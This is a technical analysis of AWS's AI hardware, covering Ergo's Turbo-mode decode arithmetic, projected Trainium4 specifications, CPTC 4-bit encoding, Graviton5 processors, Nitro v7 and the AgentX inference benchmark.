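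The model in the earlier example needs 120 exchanges per token. At 2,200 tokens per second, each exchange could take at most 3.8 microseconds, but an exchange over Trainium3's links takes almost 10. Amazon's SRAM system must therefore have considerably faster links, divide the model in a way that needs fewer exchanges, or produce more than one token per pass.

### Several tokens per pass

The usual way to produce more than one token per pass is speculative decoding. A small, fast draft component predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, much as it processes a prompt. It keeps the predictions that come before the first one it rejects. According to vLLM (2026), this doesn't change the character of the output, but the gain depends on the model, the drafting method and the task. Speculative decoding probably works well for code because much of it is predictable.

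Suppose the draft component predicts three tokens at a time, so Ergo processes four per pass: those three and the last token already chosen. If each pass yields three tokens on average, generating 2,200 tokens per second requires only 733 passes per second. Each pass can then last 1.36 milliseconds, of which 120 exchanges of 10 microseconds would take 1.2 milliseconds, leaving little time for anything else.

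The amount of reading barely falls, however. Four tokens that select their experts at random need about 31 different ones, so each pass reads about 150 gigabytes in 8 bits instead of 55. That makes 110 terabytes per second, only 9% less than without speculative decoding. In a model that uses all its weights for every token, the same method would cut the reading by two-thirds. For Ergo, its main benefit would be less waiting between chips. (Neighboring tokens often select some of the same experts, which would improve the result a little.)

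Long conversations increase the requirement further. In the example model with 60 layers and mostly sliding-window attention, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a KV cache of about 3 gigabytes. Reading the cache for every token adds only 6% to the 55 gigabytes read for the weights. At Ergo's maximum of about a million tokens, the cache would grow to 32 gigabytes and add almost 60%. An agent that has been working for hours is therefore likely to run slower than one that has just started.

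### A peak speed without a price

The figure of "up to 2,200" tokens per second is a maximum, and it comes from Amazon. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* listed a price for Bedrock's offer on 3 December but no measured speed. The figure applies only to Ergo. A model with more active parameters, or one that FMR did not design alongside the hardware, could be much slower on the same chips.

Ergo's longest possible answer, 128,000 tokens, would take more than five minutes at 400 tokens per second and less than one at 2,200. The gain for a whole task would be smaller, because Ergo also spends time reading and running tools. It takes 14.3 minutes on average for a task in Amazon's AI SWE test, against 21.7 for Kimi, and costs $1.41 against $1.58. If it spent half of those 14.3 minutes generating text at 400 tokens per second, Turbo mode would make that half 5.5 times as fast and cut the total to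 about 8.5 minutes, which is 1.7 times as fast overall.

Amazon has not yet set a price for Turbo mode. At Bedrock's standard price of $3 per million tokens, a user who received 2,200 tokens per second without a break would pay $24 an hour for 7.9 million tokens. Holding the 626-gigabyte version of Ergo would take about 600 chips with a gigabyte of SRAM each. If those chips served only that user, Amazon would earn four cents an hour per chip, which might not even cover the electricity. Amazon must therefore process many users' answers on the same chips at once or charge far more than the standard price.

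## Trainium4 and what its announced multiples amount to

Trainium4 is still in development, so every figure for it is a projection by Amazon, usually a multiple of Trainium3. In December 2025 the company was aiming for 6 times the compute and 4 times the memory bandwidth. A year later the targets were 10 times the compute and 5 times the bandwidth. Haranas quotes Garman as referring in the keynote to "the chip-level performance that we're seeing", which could mean early chips or simulations. Customers can't check the figures until the first Trainium4 UltraServers go into production, planned for the second half of 2027.

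According to 智东西, AWS says the compute used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is growing more than fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, it would grow 9 to 18 times between Trainium3's release and the second half of 2027, so a chip 10 times as fast would at best roughly keep up.

### From multiples to absolute figures

The "10 times" applies only to FP4 arithmetic. AWS gives 5 times for FP8 and 9 times for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training.

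Converting the FP4 multiple into petaflops requires Trainium3's FP4 rate, but the 2.52 petaflops in its specifications are for FP8. Many chips calculate twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If Trainium3 did, Trainium4 would reach 50.4 petaflops in FP4 and only 12.6 in FP8, an odd four-to-one ratio for numbers half the size. If Trainium3 runs at the same rate in both formats, Trainium4 would reach 25.2 and 12.6 petaflops, the usual two-to-one ratio. Trainium3 also has circuits for storing weights in 4 bits while calculating in 8, which suggests that its rates are equal.

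| Per chip | Trainium3 | Multiple | Trainium4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at FP4 | 2.52 petaflops (inferred) | 10 | 25.2 petaflops |
| Arithmetic at FP8 | 2.52 petaflops | 5 | 12.6 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 GB | 2 | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.9 TB/s | 5 | 24.5 TB/s |
| Bandwidth to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2 | 4 TB/s |
| Chips in one scale-up domain | up to 144 | 8 | up to 1,152 |

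Much of Trainium4's ninefold gain in BF16 may only make up for Trainium3 having hardly improved on Trainium2 in 16-bit arithmetic. If Trainium4 is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, it reaches 6.3 petaflops. A ninth of that is 0.7 petaflops for Trainium3, about the same as the 0.667 petaflops that AWS lists for Trainium2 in another 16-bit format.

A full domain of 1,152 chips would have 332 terabytes of memory and reach 29,000 petaflops in FP4, 80 times as much as a Trainium3 UltraServer. Each chip would deliver ten times the performance, and the domain would have eight times as many chips.

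Large domains also break down more often. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a group of 144 would lose one about every 13 days, and a group of 1,152 about every 38 hours. AWS is therefore building redundancy into the system's components so that long training runs can continue.

### Which workloads gain most and least

Trainium4's FP8 throughput and memory bandwidth both grow fivefold, so the chip can still perform about 514 operations for each byte it fetches. In FP4, that ratio doubles to about 1,029. Each FP4 weight takes up half a byte, so the chip must use it for about 257 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. The threshold for Trainium3 with 4-bit weights is about 129 tokens.

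An operator who already stores weights in 4 bits would therefore need prompts or batches twice as large to keep Trainium4's arithmetic units busy. In a model like Ergo, where each expert processes one token in 32, the minimum size rises from about 4,100 tokens to 8,200.

Prefill of long prompts in FP4 speeds up the most, by up to 10 times. Decode for a single user speeds up by at most 5 times because it depends on memory bandwidth. Work that depends on the links between chips speeds up by less than 5 times. This partly applies to training, because chips must regularly combine the model updates they compute. Suppose a BF16 training run on Trainium3 spends 80% of its time on arithmetic and 20% on moving data between chips. Trainium4 would cut the arithmetic time to a ninth and the data-movement time to a half, making the run 5.3 times as fast.

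Fast decode on a small group of chips may gain the least from Trainium4. In an example with Ergo on eight Trainium3 chips, each token requires reading 55 gigabytes and an assumed 120 exchanges of 10 microseconds each, as in the earlier example with 60 layers. Reading takes 1.4 milliseconds and the exchanges take 1.2, which gives about 380 tokens per second. Eight Trainium4 chips would cut the reading to 0.28 milliseconds, but doubling the links' bandwidth does little for exchanges this short, which consist mostly of delay. If the delay stayed the same, the speed would rise to about 675 tokens per second, only 1.8 times as fast. That may be one reason AWS also plans to pair Trainium4 with the SRAM chip.

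Some workloads could gain more than any single multiple suggests. In the batching example, one Trainium3 had room for a 100-billion-parameter model and 44 users, while one Trainium4 would have room for the same model and 188 users.

| 100-billion-parameter model, memory full | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 44 | 188 |
| Time to read the memory once | 29.4 ms | 11.8 ms |
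| Tokens per second for each user | 34 | 85 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 1,500 | about 16,000 |

The total rises almost 11-fold, although bandwidth grows only fivefold and capacity only twofold. The weights take up the same space as before, so all the added memory is available for users. The effect is smaller when an operator has already spread the model across many chips, because the weights then take up little of each chip's memory.

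### What "twice as power-efficient" could mean

Garman also said that Trainium4 would be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3, but he did not say what he was measuring. AWS's list of the chip's gains does not include power.

Efficiency usually means work per unit of energy. If Garman was comparing peak FP4 arithmetic, 10 times the work at twice the efficiency would require 5 times the power. If he was comparing FP8 arithmetic, or text generation that depends on memory bandwidth, 5 times the work would require 2.5 times the power.

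The smaller increase seems more plausible. A chip uses roughly the same power to perform a given number of FP8 operations as it does to perform twice as many in FP4. At 2.5 times Trainium3's power, Trainium4 would be twice as efficient in FP8 and four times as efficient in FP4. Amazon would then be quoting its best figure for compute but a lower one for efficiency. That would be odd for a keynote, but it is possible if the efficiency figure describes typical use.

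Neither version includes a wattage. Tom's Hardware lists 1,400 watts for Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300 systems, but has no figure for Trainium3. If Trainium3 used 1,000 watts, Trainium4 would use 2,500 or 5,000, and a domain of 1,152 chips would use 2.9 or 5.8 megawatts, not counting processors, switches and cooling. The difference matters to AWS because a data center with a fixed power supply would get only twice as much output from the new chips, however fast each one is.

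### AI agents in the circuit design

AWS partly attributes the higher compute target to AI agents that helped it reduce the power consumption of the chip's arithmetic circuits. Many arrangements of transistors can perform the same multiplication, and finding the one that uses the least power takes a lot of trial and error.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments in parallel. In each one, an agent proposed a change to the circuit. Formal methods, which prove mathematically whether a circuit behaves as specified, then eliminated the designs that didn't. Standard chip-design software simulated the speed and power consumption of the rest, and AWS selected the best. Each round built on earlier ones.

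智东西 reports that this took less than a week, compared with months in the past, and made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. If that means 30% more work for the same energy, the circuit uses 23% less energy per operation.

The task suits agents well because software can check every proposal. An agent doesn't need to be right very often if a proof eliminates its mistakes and a simulation measures its successes.

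But the improvement cannot explain the whole increase from 6 to 10, which is 67%. A 30% efficiency gain would allow only 30% more arithmetic for the same power, even if it applied to the entire chip. The rest must come from other changes or a larger power budget. AWS mentions dozens of architectural optimizations, including dedicated hardware for converting numbers into formats with shared scaling factors. Some chips do this conversion in software, which takes extra computing time.

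### Getting more out of four bits

Shared scaling factors recover only part of the precision that 4-bit formats lose. Nvidia's NVFP4 shares each factor among 16 numbers instead of MXFP4's 32. Nvidia says the smaller groups reduce the effect of unusually large numbers on the others. But each number still has its own 4 bits, and the chip decodes it separately.

Trainium4 will have hardware for another method, Computed Permutation Trellis Coding (CPTC), which encodes up to 256 numbers together at 1 to 6 bits each. Amazon puts CPTC's precision at 98% of the theoretical limit in *AWS Trainium4 delivers the full value of 4-bit AI* (Diamant, 2026).

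AWS compared it with two simpler methods. After a mathematical mixing step, a model's weights roughly follow a bell curve, with most of them near the center. The first method spaces the 16 possible values evenly, which wastes several on numbers that rarely occur, and achieves 78%. The second places them closer together near the center and achieves 84%.

AWS's percentages fit a standard result from information theory. For numbers on a bell curve with a variance of 1, no method that uses R bits per number can have an average squared error below 2^(−2R). Reaching an error of D therefore takes at least −½ log₂ D bits, which is how many bits a method with that error is effectively worth. The best possible set of 16 values, which takes 4 bits per number, has an error of about 0.0095, so it is effectively worth 3.36 bits, or 84% of 4. Since that matches AWS's second score, the percentages are probably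 effective bits divided by actual bits.

| Method, at 4 bits per number | AWS's score | Effective bits | Average squared error | Compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced values | 78% | 3.12 | 0.0132 | 3.4 times |
| Values closer together near the center | 84% | 3.36 | 0.0095 | 2.4 times |
| CPTC | 98% | 3.92 | 0.0044 | 1.1 times |
| Theoretical limit | 100% | 4 | 0.0039 | 1 |

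If this interpretation is right, CPTC makes only a third of the error of evenly spaced values while using the same number of bits.

Encoding numbers together helps because each stored bit can affect more than one of them. In trellis-coded quantization, the family of methods that CPTC belongs to, the meaning of a bit depends on the bits before it. Here is a very small version with one bit per number:

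| | Current bit is 0 | Current bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous bit was 0** | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| **Previous bit was 1** | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose we want to store the numbers 0.6, 1.4, −0.4 and −1.6, and treat the bit before the first bit as 0. The bits 1, 1, 0, 0 decode to 0.5, 1.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so each number is off by 0.1. An ordinary one-bit code, with two values such as −0.8 and 0.8, would also need four bits, but its errors would be 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8.

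These four numbers happen to suit the code, but the pair −0.4 and −1.6 doesn't. The first number can be rounded to −1.5 or 0.5, and 0.5 is slightly closer. But choosing 0.5 means storing a 1, which leaves only −0.5 and 1.5 for the second number and gives a total squared error of 2.02. Choosing −1.5 first keeps −1.5 available for the second number and reduces the total to 1.22.

The encoder therefore has to compare whole sequences. It doesn't have to try all of them, because at each number it can keep just the best sequence ending in 0 and the best one ending in 1.

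Even 1.22 is worse than the ordinary code's 0.80 for this pair. Practical trellis codes use more of the earlier bits, which makes many more values available and such bad cases rarer.

Decoding is much easier than encoding because the chip only has to follow the rule from one bit to the next. The word "computed" in CPTC's name suggests that Trainium4 calculates each value from the stored bits instead of looking it up in a large table. According to 智东西, the chip decodes entirely in hardware, with almost no added work for the arithmetic units.

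Customers could use CPTC to improve a 4-bit model or to shrink it to 3 bits at similar quality. Shrinking it looks realistic. If CPTC also reaches 98% at 3 bits, it would provide 2.94 effective bits, slightly less than the 3.12 of evenly spaced 4-bit values. At 3 bits, the chip would fetch a quarter less data for the weights, which could make decode up to a third faster.

Smaller errors in the weights don't guarantee equally good answers, though. Researchers could test the quality of the answers in software before the chip arrives, provided Amazon publishes the full method.

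CPTC can also compress the KV cache, and in AWS's tests it made the cache 3.54 times smaller with almost no loss of quality. The original cache was most likely 16-bit, because 16 divided by 3.54 is about 4.5 bits per number, a plausible size for a 4-bit method with some overhead. Many operators already use 8-bit caches, which CPTC would make only about 1.8 times smaller.

In the batching example, which assumed 8-bit caches, each user's cache would shrink from 1 gigabyte to about 0.57. A Trainium4 chip would then have room for about 330 users instead of 188, or for the same 188 users with conversations almost 1.8 times as long. For a conversation of a million tokens, the earlier example model's cache would shrink from 32 gigabytes to about 18, which would also leave less data to read for each new token.

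The cache is harder to compress than the weights because the chip has to encode new cache entries quickly enough not to delay the answer. An operator encodes the weights once, before anyone uses the model, and can take hours to do it.

### NeuronLink and NVLink Fusion

The announced doubling of bandwidth between chips applies to NeuronLink, Amazon's own link technology. In December 2025 Amazon also said it was designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies build Nvidia's NVLink into systems with their own chips. NVLink connects Nvidia's GPUs in a scale-up domain. Nvidia describes NVLink Fusion as a platform for whole racks, with a network of suppliers, and says it should help AWS deploy Trainium4 faster.

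Amazon planned to put Trainium4, Graviton and its EFA network into MGX racks, which follow a standard Nvidia design. AWS could then use the same type of rack for either GPU servers or Trainium servers. A shared rack design does not mean that a GPU and a Trainium chip would work on the same model as one machine, and Amazon does not claim this in its description.

When AWS and Nvidia expanded their partnership in August 2026, they repeated that the next generation of Trainium would support NVLink Fusion, according to IT168's *亚马逊云科技和英伟达扩大战略合作，共建下一代AI基础设施* (2026). They also said Annapurna would work with Nvidia and memory manufacturers to use NVHBM, Nvidia's custom version of high-bandwidth memory, which is meant to be faster and use less energy.

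NVHBM may not explain the increase in Trainium4's bandwidth target from 4 to 5 times. The announcement doesn't specify which Trainium generation will use the new memory, and August 2026 was rather late to change the memory of a chip due in the second half of 2027, so NVHBM may be intended for a later chip.

Amazon's plans thus include both NVLink Fusion and NeuronLink. AWS might offer some Trainium4 servers with NeuronLink and others with NVLink, or start with one and add the other later. 智东西's account of the December 2026 presentation mentions only NeuronLink, so the doubled bandwidth applies to Amazon's own links. A version with NVLink could have a different bandwidth and maximum number of chips.

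### Trainium4 beside Nvidia's GPUs

Trainium4 looks much stronger next to Nvidia's 2025 chips than next to those on sale now. The table adds the specifications Nvidia gave in January 2026 for Rubin, the successor to the B300. AWS began renting servers with Rubin GPUs to customers on 1 December 2026.

| | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin | Trainium4 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
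| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 24.5 TB/s |
| Arithmetic at FP4 | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops for training, 50 for inference | 25.2 petaflops |
| Available | Since 2025 | Since 2026 | Second half of 2027 |

Trainium4 would have three times the bandwidth of the B300 and 1.7 times its FP4 arithmetic throughput. It would have only 11% more bandwidth than Rubin and considerably less arithmetic throughput, and it would arrive at least seven months after Rubin. Trainium4 and Rubin could be close in decode speed, but Rubin should be faster at prefill.

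Amazon's clearest advantage would be the size of its scale-up domain, which would link up to 1,152 chips, compared with 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack. A larger domain is useful for training very large models and for mixture-of-experts models with experts spread over many chips. A model that fits on a few dozen chips would benefit much less.

By late 2027 Trainium4 may also have to compete with Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. In March 2025 Nvidia originally planned to release Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, with a terabyte of memory and 100 petaflops of FP4 arithmetic. That would be about four times Trainium4's arithmetic and more than three times its memory, but the package would have four large processor dies, so it would be expensive and use a lot of power. AWS plans to install Rubin Ultra GPUs in 2027 and 2028, according to 권 (2026), *아마존, 엔비디아 GPU 200만개 추가…엔비디아 "내년 더 성장*.

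Rubin is also a rough guide to how far real performance can fall short of the specifications. It has 2.75 times the B300's memory bandwidth and 3.3 times its FP4 compute for inference, but Garman said AWS's Vera Rubin servers have 2.5 times the inference performance of its GB300 servers. If Trainium4 falls short to a similar degree, its typical gain over Trainium3 will be closer to the fivefold figure in Amazon's list than to the tenfold one. A buyer would also need to know the price, since a slower chip can be the better choice if it costs much less.

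## Graviton5, the general-purpose processor

AI servers also need a general-purpose processor, or central processing unit (CPU), and Graviton5 is Amazon's latest. CPUs run operating systems, databases and most other software. Each CPU core can run its own program and use the result of one step to select the next. An accelerator has far more arithmetic units but is fast only when it applies the same operation to large blocks of numbers. Compiling a program or searching a database involves many conditional steps and little repetitive arithmetic, so that work usually runs on a CPU.

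### Why agents need so many CPUs

Running a chatbot requires fairly little work from the CPU, which turns text into tokens, groups users' requests into batches and sends work to the accelerator. AWS's Trainium3 servers use Graviton as the CPU alongside the accelerators, according to Arm, which designs Graviton's cores.

Agents add much more CPU work because CPUs also run their tools, such as the tests for a bug fix. Buck (2026), in *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*, writes that CPUs also retrieve the information agents need and support training. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, for example, CPUs run the tests for every practice answer.

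A slow CPU can also waste accelerator capacity. While a tool runs, the accelerator can work for other users, but the waiting agent's KV cache either keeps taking up memory or has to move elsewhere and back.

The CPU matters more as models get faster. In the earlier example, Ergo spent half of a 14.3-minute task generating text, and Turbo mode cut the total to about 8.5 minutes. Work other than generating text then takes up 85% of the time. If five of those minutes are tool use, a CPU that is 25% faster saves one minute, which is 12% of the task with Turbo mode and 7% without it.

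Agents also need isolation, since the code they write may be faulty or malicious. AWS's new Nitro Sandboxes run each workload in its own small virtual machine with a separate operating system kernel. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) gives a limit of five sandboxes per virtual CPU, the unit in which AWS rents out processors, so a server with 192 virtual CPUs could hold up to 960 sandboxes. The sandboxes can't use GPUs, and they get only half the computing power on processors whose cores each run two threads (streams of instructions) at once. Graviton5 should avoid that loss because each of its 192 cores runs one thread and is rented out as one virtual CPU.

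### Graviton5's specifications

Amazon's pages give Graviton5's core count, memory speed and 3-nanometer process, but describe its cache only relative to Graviton4. 中华网's *亚马逊AWS Graviton5处理器全面可用，代际性能提升25%* (2026) reports some of the missing details from the analyst Ian Cutress, who says TSMC manufactures the chip.

| | Graviton5 | Compared with Graviton4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 192, Arm's Neoverse V3 design | Twice as many per processor |
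| L3 cache, the fast memory that cores share | About 180 or 192 MB, depending on the source | 5 times as much, or 2.6 times per core |
| Delay between cores | No absolute figure | Up to 33% lower |
| Memory | DDR5 at 8,800 million transfers per second, 12 channels | 5,600 million transfers per second |
| Connections to other devices | 96 lanes of PCIe Gen 6 | First CPU at AWS with this generation |

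The 180-megabyte figure comes from Techzine's *AWS deploys Graviton5 for memory-intensive workloads*, which cites Tom's Hardware. Cutress's figure of 1 megabyte per core gives a total of 192 megabytes.

Graviton4 servers could also have 192 cores, but they needed two linked processors, and Technology Magazine (2026) reports that this added latency. Graviton5 has all its cores in one package, which shortens the distance between them. The package still contains more than one piece of silicon, since Cutress lists a 420-gigabyte-per-second link between the pieces.

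Graviton5's memory is 57% faster than Graviton4's, but each processor has twice as many cores to supply. Each channel moves 8 bytes per transfer, so 12 channels provide about 845 gigabytes per second. Unless AWS also increased the number of channels per processor, each core gets about 21% less bandwidth than before. The larger cache makes up for some of this because the cores need to access memory less often.

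Trainium3 has almost six times Graviton5's memory bandwidth, which limits how far the CPU can replace an accelerator. For one user of the 100-billion-parameter model in the batching example, Graviton5 could generate at most about 8 tokens per second, and Trainium3 about 49. A one-billion-parameter model could run about a hundred times as fast as the larger model on Graviton5, so small models can be practical on a CPU.

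### Measured gains

AWS's June 2026 general-release post, *Now available*, compares the standard Graviton5 instances (M9g) with their Graviton4 predecessors (M8g). The post and Amazon's article about the chip both include customers' results.

| Workload | Gain over Graviton4 | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| General computing | Up to 25% | AWS |
| Web applications | Up to 35% | AWS |
| Machine learning inference | Up to 35% | AWS |
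| Databases | Up to 30% | AWS |
| ClickHouse, a database for analytics | 36% | ClickHouse |
| Monitoring of customers' software | 36% more throughput per core | Honeycomb |
| Jira, project management software | 30% | Atlassian |
| Transactions in the SAP HANA Cloud database | 35% to 60% | SAP |
| Search on Airbnb | Up to 20% | Airbnb |

AWS's percentages presumably compare instances with the same number of cores. Since a Graviton5 processor has twice as many cores as a Graviton4, the whole processor could do up to 2.5 times as much work. This matters to AWS, which has to buy and power the processors, but a customer who rents eight cores will only see the 25% improvement.

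Honeycomb's result is probably the most informative because the company ran both generations side by side on production work for six months. But AWS chose which customers to quote, and it was unlikely to include one with a disappointing result.

Only Airbnb's test compares Graviton5 with competitors. On its search workload, Graviton5 was up to 25% faster than "other system architectures of the same generation". Airbnb doesn't name the chips, but they are most likely from AMD or Intel. Airbnb's two figures would make even Graviton4 about 4% faster than these newer competitors, but both are maximums and may come from different tests.

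Comparisons like this also depend on how a virtual CPU is defined. A virtual CPU is a whole core on Graviton5 but may be only half a core on a processor that runs two threads per core, so an instance with eight virtual CPUs could have eight cores or four. A fair test would measure work per dollar, ideally on the customer's own software, since the gains in the table range from 20% to 60%.

### The new instances of December 2026

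AWS announced six new Graviton5 instance types at re:Invent. They extend the earlier ones in three directions:

| Maximum per instance | Earlier Graviton5 instances | New instances |
|---|---|---|
| Network bandwidth | 100 gigabits per second (M9g) | 600 gigabits per second (C9gn) |
| Local storage | 11.4 TB (M9gd) | 120 TB |
| Memory | 1.5 TB (R9g) | 3 TB |

Amazon calls the network type C9gn. Dotson calls it G9gn, which is probably a typo, because AWS's G-series instances have GPUs. The C means that the instance is for computing-heavy work, the 9 is the generation, and the small letters stand for Graviton and networking.

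C9gn has the same maximum network bandwidth as its Graviton4 predecessor, C8gn, which AWS (2026) lists at 600 gigabits per second in a notice from August. Amazon nevertheless calls C9gn's network the fastest of any general-purpose cloud instance. C9gn's advantages over C8gn must come from its newer processor and network card.

The extra local storage saves customers from moving large datasets over the network. Copying 120 terabytes to another machine takes about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 100 gigabits per second, or 27 minutes at 600. A data warehouse that keeps its data on local drives can start reading immediately.

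The instances with more memory suit vector search, which agents often use to find relevant documents. A model converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists for a billion passages, with 1,024 two-byte numbers each, need about 2 terabytes. They would fit into the memory of one of the new instances but not into that of the largest R9g.

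### Nitro v7

Earlier Graviton5 instances such as M9g use the sixth generation of Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and security in place of the CPU. C9gn uses the seventh. One Nitro v7 card can carry 1.6 terabits per second, so a v6 card could carry 400 gigabits. C8gn must therefore have needed at least two v6 cards to reach 600 gigabits per second. A single v7 card could carry that with a terabit to spare, so AWS could use less hardware or offer faster instances later.

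Haranas quotes Garman as saying that the v7 card also handles 50% more packets per second and has 10 times the message passing rate. Networks divide data into packets, and each packet needs some processing regardless of its size. Traffic that consists of tiny packets, such as short database requests, can therefore speed up by only 50%. Using the full fourfold bandwidth would require packets about 2.7 times as large on average as those that filled a v6 card's bandwidth.

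A message is a complete piece of data that one program sends to another, and it takes at least one packet. If the message rate grew tenfold but the packet rate only 1.5-fold, the work v6 did for each message must have slowed it down, not the number of packets. Removing that bottleneck matters most for AI models spread over many machines, because those machines constantly exchange short messages. 金融界 reports that AWS will use v7 with the fifth generation of EFA to connect thousands of Amazon's AI chips over a fully encrypted network.

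With Graviton5, AWS also introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, security software that controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. AWS uses formal verification to prove that the engine keeps virtual machines apart. This is a stronger guarantee than testing, which can cover only some of the possible cases, but it still depends on the proof's assumptions, which AWS describes in a technical paper. For agents, the engine provides a second barrier, because code that broke out of its sandbox would still be inside one customer's virtual machine.

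### Adoption, by Amazon's own count

Amazon is the source of all the main adoption figures, and most are hard to interpret without more detail:

| Amazon's figure, December 2026 | Missing detail |
|---|---|
| More than 180,000 customers worldwide | How much each of them uses |
| Over 98% of the 1,000 largest EC2 customers | Whether Graviton runs most of their work or just a few servers |
| More Graviton capacity added in the past three years than all other processors combined | How Amazon measures capacity, and Graviton's share of all the servers in use |
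| About $11.8 billion in savings for customers since 2018 | What Amazon assumes they would have paid otherwise |

The number of Graviton customers has risen quickly. AWS reported more than 120,000 in June 2026, and Schultz reported more than 130,000 in July. The December figure is 38% higher than July's. The increase could reflect demand for agents, but Amazon may also have begun counting customers who use Graviton only indirectly, through services such as its managed databases.

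The capacity claim is consistent with earlier ones. Amazon's *Fifth generation chip provides the best price performance* (2025) said that Graviton had supplied more than half of new CPU capacity for three years in a row. That share covers only new capacity, and AWS still runs many of the processors it has bought from other companies since 2006. During the 2025 Prime Day sale, Graviton provided more than 40% of the EC2 computing power that Amazon.com used (InfoQ, 2026), so other processors may still have done more than half of the work.

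Meta is one of Graviton's largest customers. In April 2026 it agreed to deploy tens of millions of Graviton cores, starting with Graviton5, for AI work such as code generation, search and coordinating agents' tasks, according to Amazon's *The deal helps power the agentic workloads behind Meta’s AI efforts*. Ten million cores require about 52,000 Graviton5 processors. Amazon says Meta rents the processors as bare-metal instances, which give it direct access to whole servers, and runs its own virtual machines on them. Schultz says Anthropic also uses tens of millions of cores.

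By December, Amazon was saying that Meta uses these cores for workloads related to Muse, its AI agent. Roach (2026), in *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores*, describes Muse agents also running on AMD processors, with two cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, the same size as AWS's M9g.large instance. At two cores per agent, 10 million cores could run five million agents at once.

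Demand may exceed AWS's supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders that two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Meta gobbles up AWS Graviton capacity*. Xie and colleagues think Amazon could sell the processors to outside buyers.

### Whose processors Graviton replaces

Graviton mainly takes business from Intel and AMD, whose processors AWS would otherwise have to buy for the same work. TweakTown's *Amazon's Graviton5 processor will go head-to-head with Intel and AMD* also names the two companies as competitors. Their processors use the x86 architecture, so software compiled for them must be recompiled to run on Graviton, which uses Arm. Recompiling can be simple for a modern web application but difficult for an old program that depends on x86 libraries. To make switching easier, AWS offers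 an AI tool that moves Java applications to Graviton.

Nvidia loses much less, because an agent that runs its tools on Graviton still needs an accelerator for the model. Graviton competes directly only with Nvidia's CPUs. Nvidia is now expanding that line, which includes Grace, its older CPU, and Vera, a new one for agents (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*). Meta also buys Nvidia's CPUs, according to Constellation Research.

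AWS is working with Nvidia to offer servers based on Vera, Buck writes, so its customers may soon be able to choose between Graviton and Vera. Because Vera also uses the Arm architecture, customers who have already adapted their software for Graviton would find it easier to move to Vera than customers who still use x86.

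## How Trainium3 performs in outside tests against Nvidia

Trainium3 is the newest Amazon AI chip that outsiders have been able to test, so any measured comparison with Nvidia depends on it.

On paper, one Trainium3 is much weaker than one Nvidia GPU from the same period. Tom's Hardware put its FP8 rate at about half that of Blackwell Ultra, the generation that includes the B300. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that Trainium3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, so its FP4 rate is about a sixth of the B300's. Its memory bandwidth is 61% of the B300's. Some observers thought the chip trailed the competition when Amazon launched it, according to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025).

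Patel and colleagues say Amazon's goal was the best performance per TCO rather than the fastest chip. Performance per TCO is output per dollar of total cost of ownership, which includes hardware, power and operation. A slower chip can beat a faster one on this measure if its total cost is low enough.

### How AgentX works

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source set of inference tests that it repeats as chips and software change. Most of the older tests use single prompts of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but agents send their whole history back to the model at every step. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test for this kind of work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) explains the test in detail.

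AgentX replays 393 sessions that SemiAnalysis staff recorded while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier requests, so a server that has kept the KV cache can skip most of the prefill. In 44% of the sessions, the agent starts helper agents, which begin with fresh prompts and cause bursts of work. The replay also keeps the pauses while the agent runs its tools, which last a median of 3.84 seconds.

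To protect its employees' privacy, SemiAnalysis removed the text and kept only a record of which 64-token blocks matched. The replay fills the blocks with artificial code-like text. This preserves the caching pattern but would make speculative decoding unrealistic, because a draft component can't predict artificial text as well as real code. AgentX therefore fixes the number of draft tokens the model accepts, using averages from a separate set of coding tasks.

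Each run fills the caches, then measures the server for an hour. The testers repeat this with different numbers of simultaneous sessions, because larger batches raise total output but slow each user down. Each run is a point on a chart, and the best points for a chip form its curve. The horizontal axis shows the per-user speed that about 90% of requests reach, and the vertical axis shows tokens per dollar of total cost of ownership.

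SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* gives three points on the curves of AMD's MI355X and Nvidia's GB200, the predecessor of the GB300. The chips run GLM-5.3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Speed per user | GB200, cost per million tokens | MI355X, cost per million tokens | GB200's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
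| 128 tokens/s | $0.04 | $0.04 | 20% (hidden by rounding) |
| 176 tokens/s | $0.05 | $0.07 | 47% |
| 223 tokens/s | $0.09 | $0.10 | 10% |

An operator should decide how fast the answers need to be, then compare the chips at that speed. At 176 tokens per second, the GB200 is clearly a better choice than the MI355X, but at 223 the two are nearly equal. Comparing the GB200 at 128 with the MI355X at 223 would mostly show that faster answers cost more on any chip. The GB200's own cost per token roughly doubles between those two speeds.

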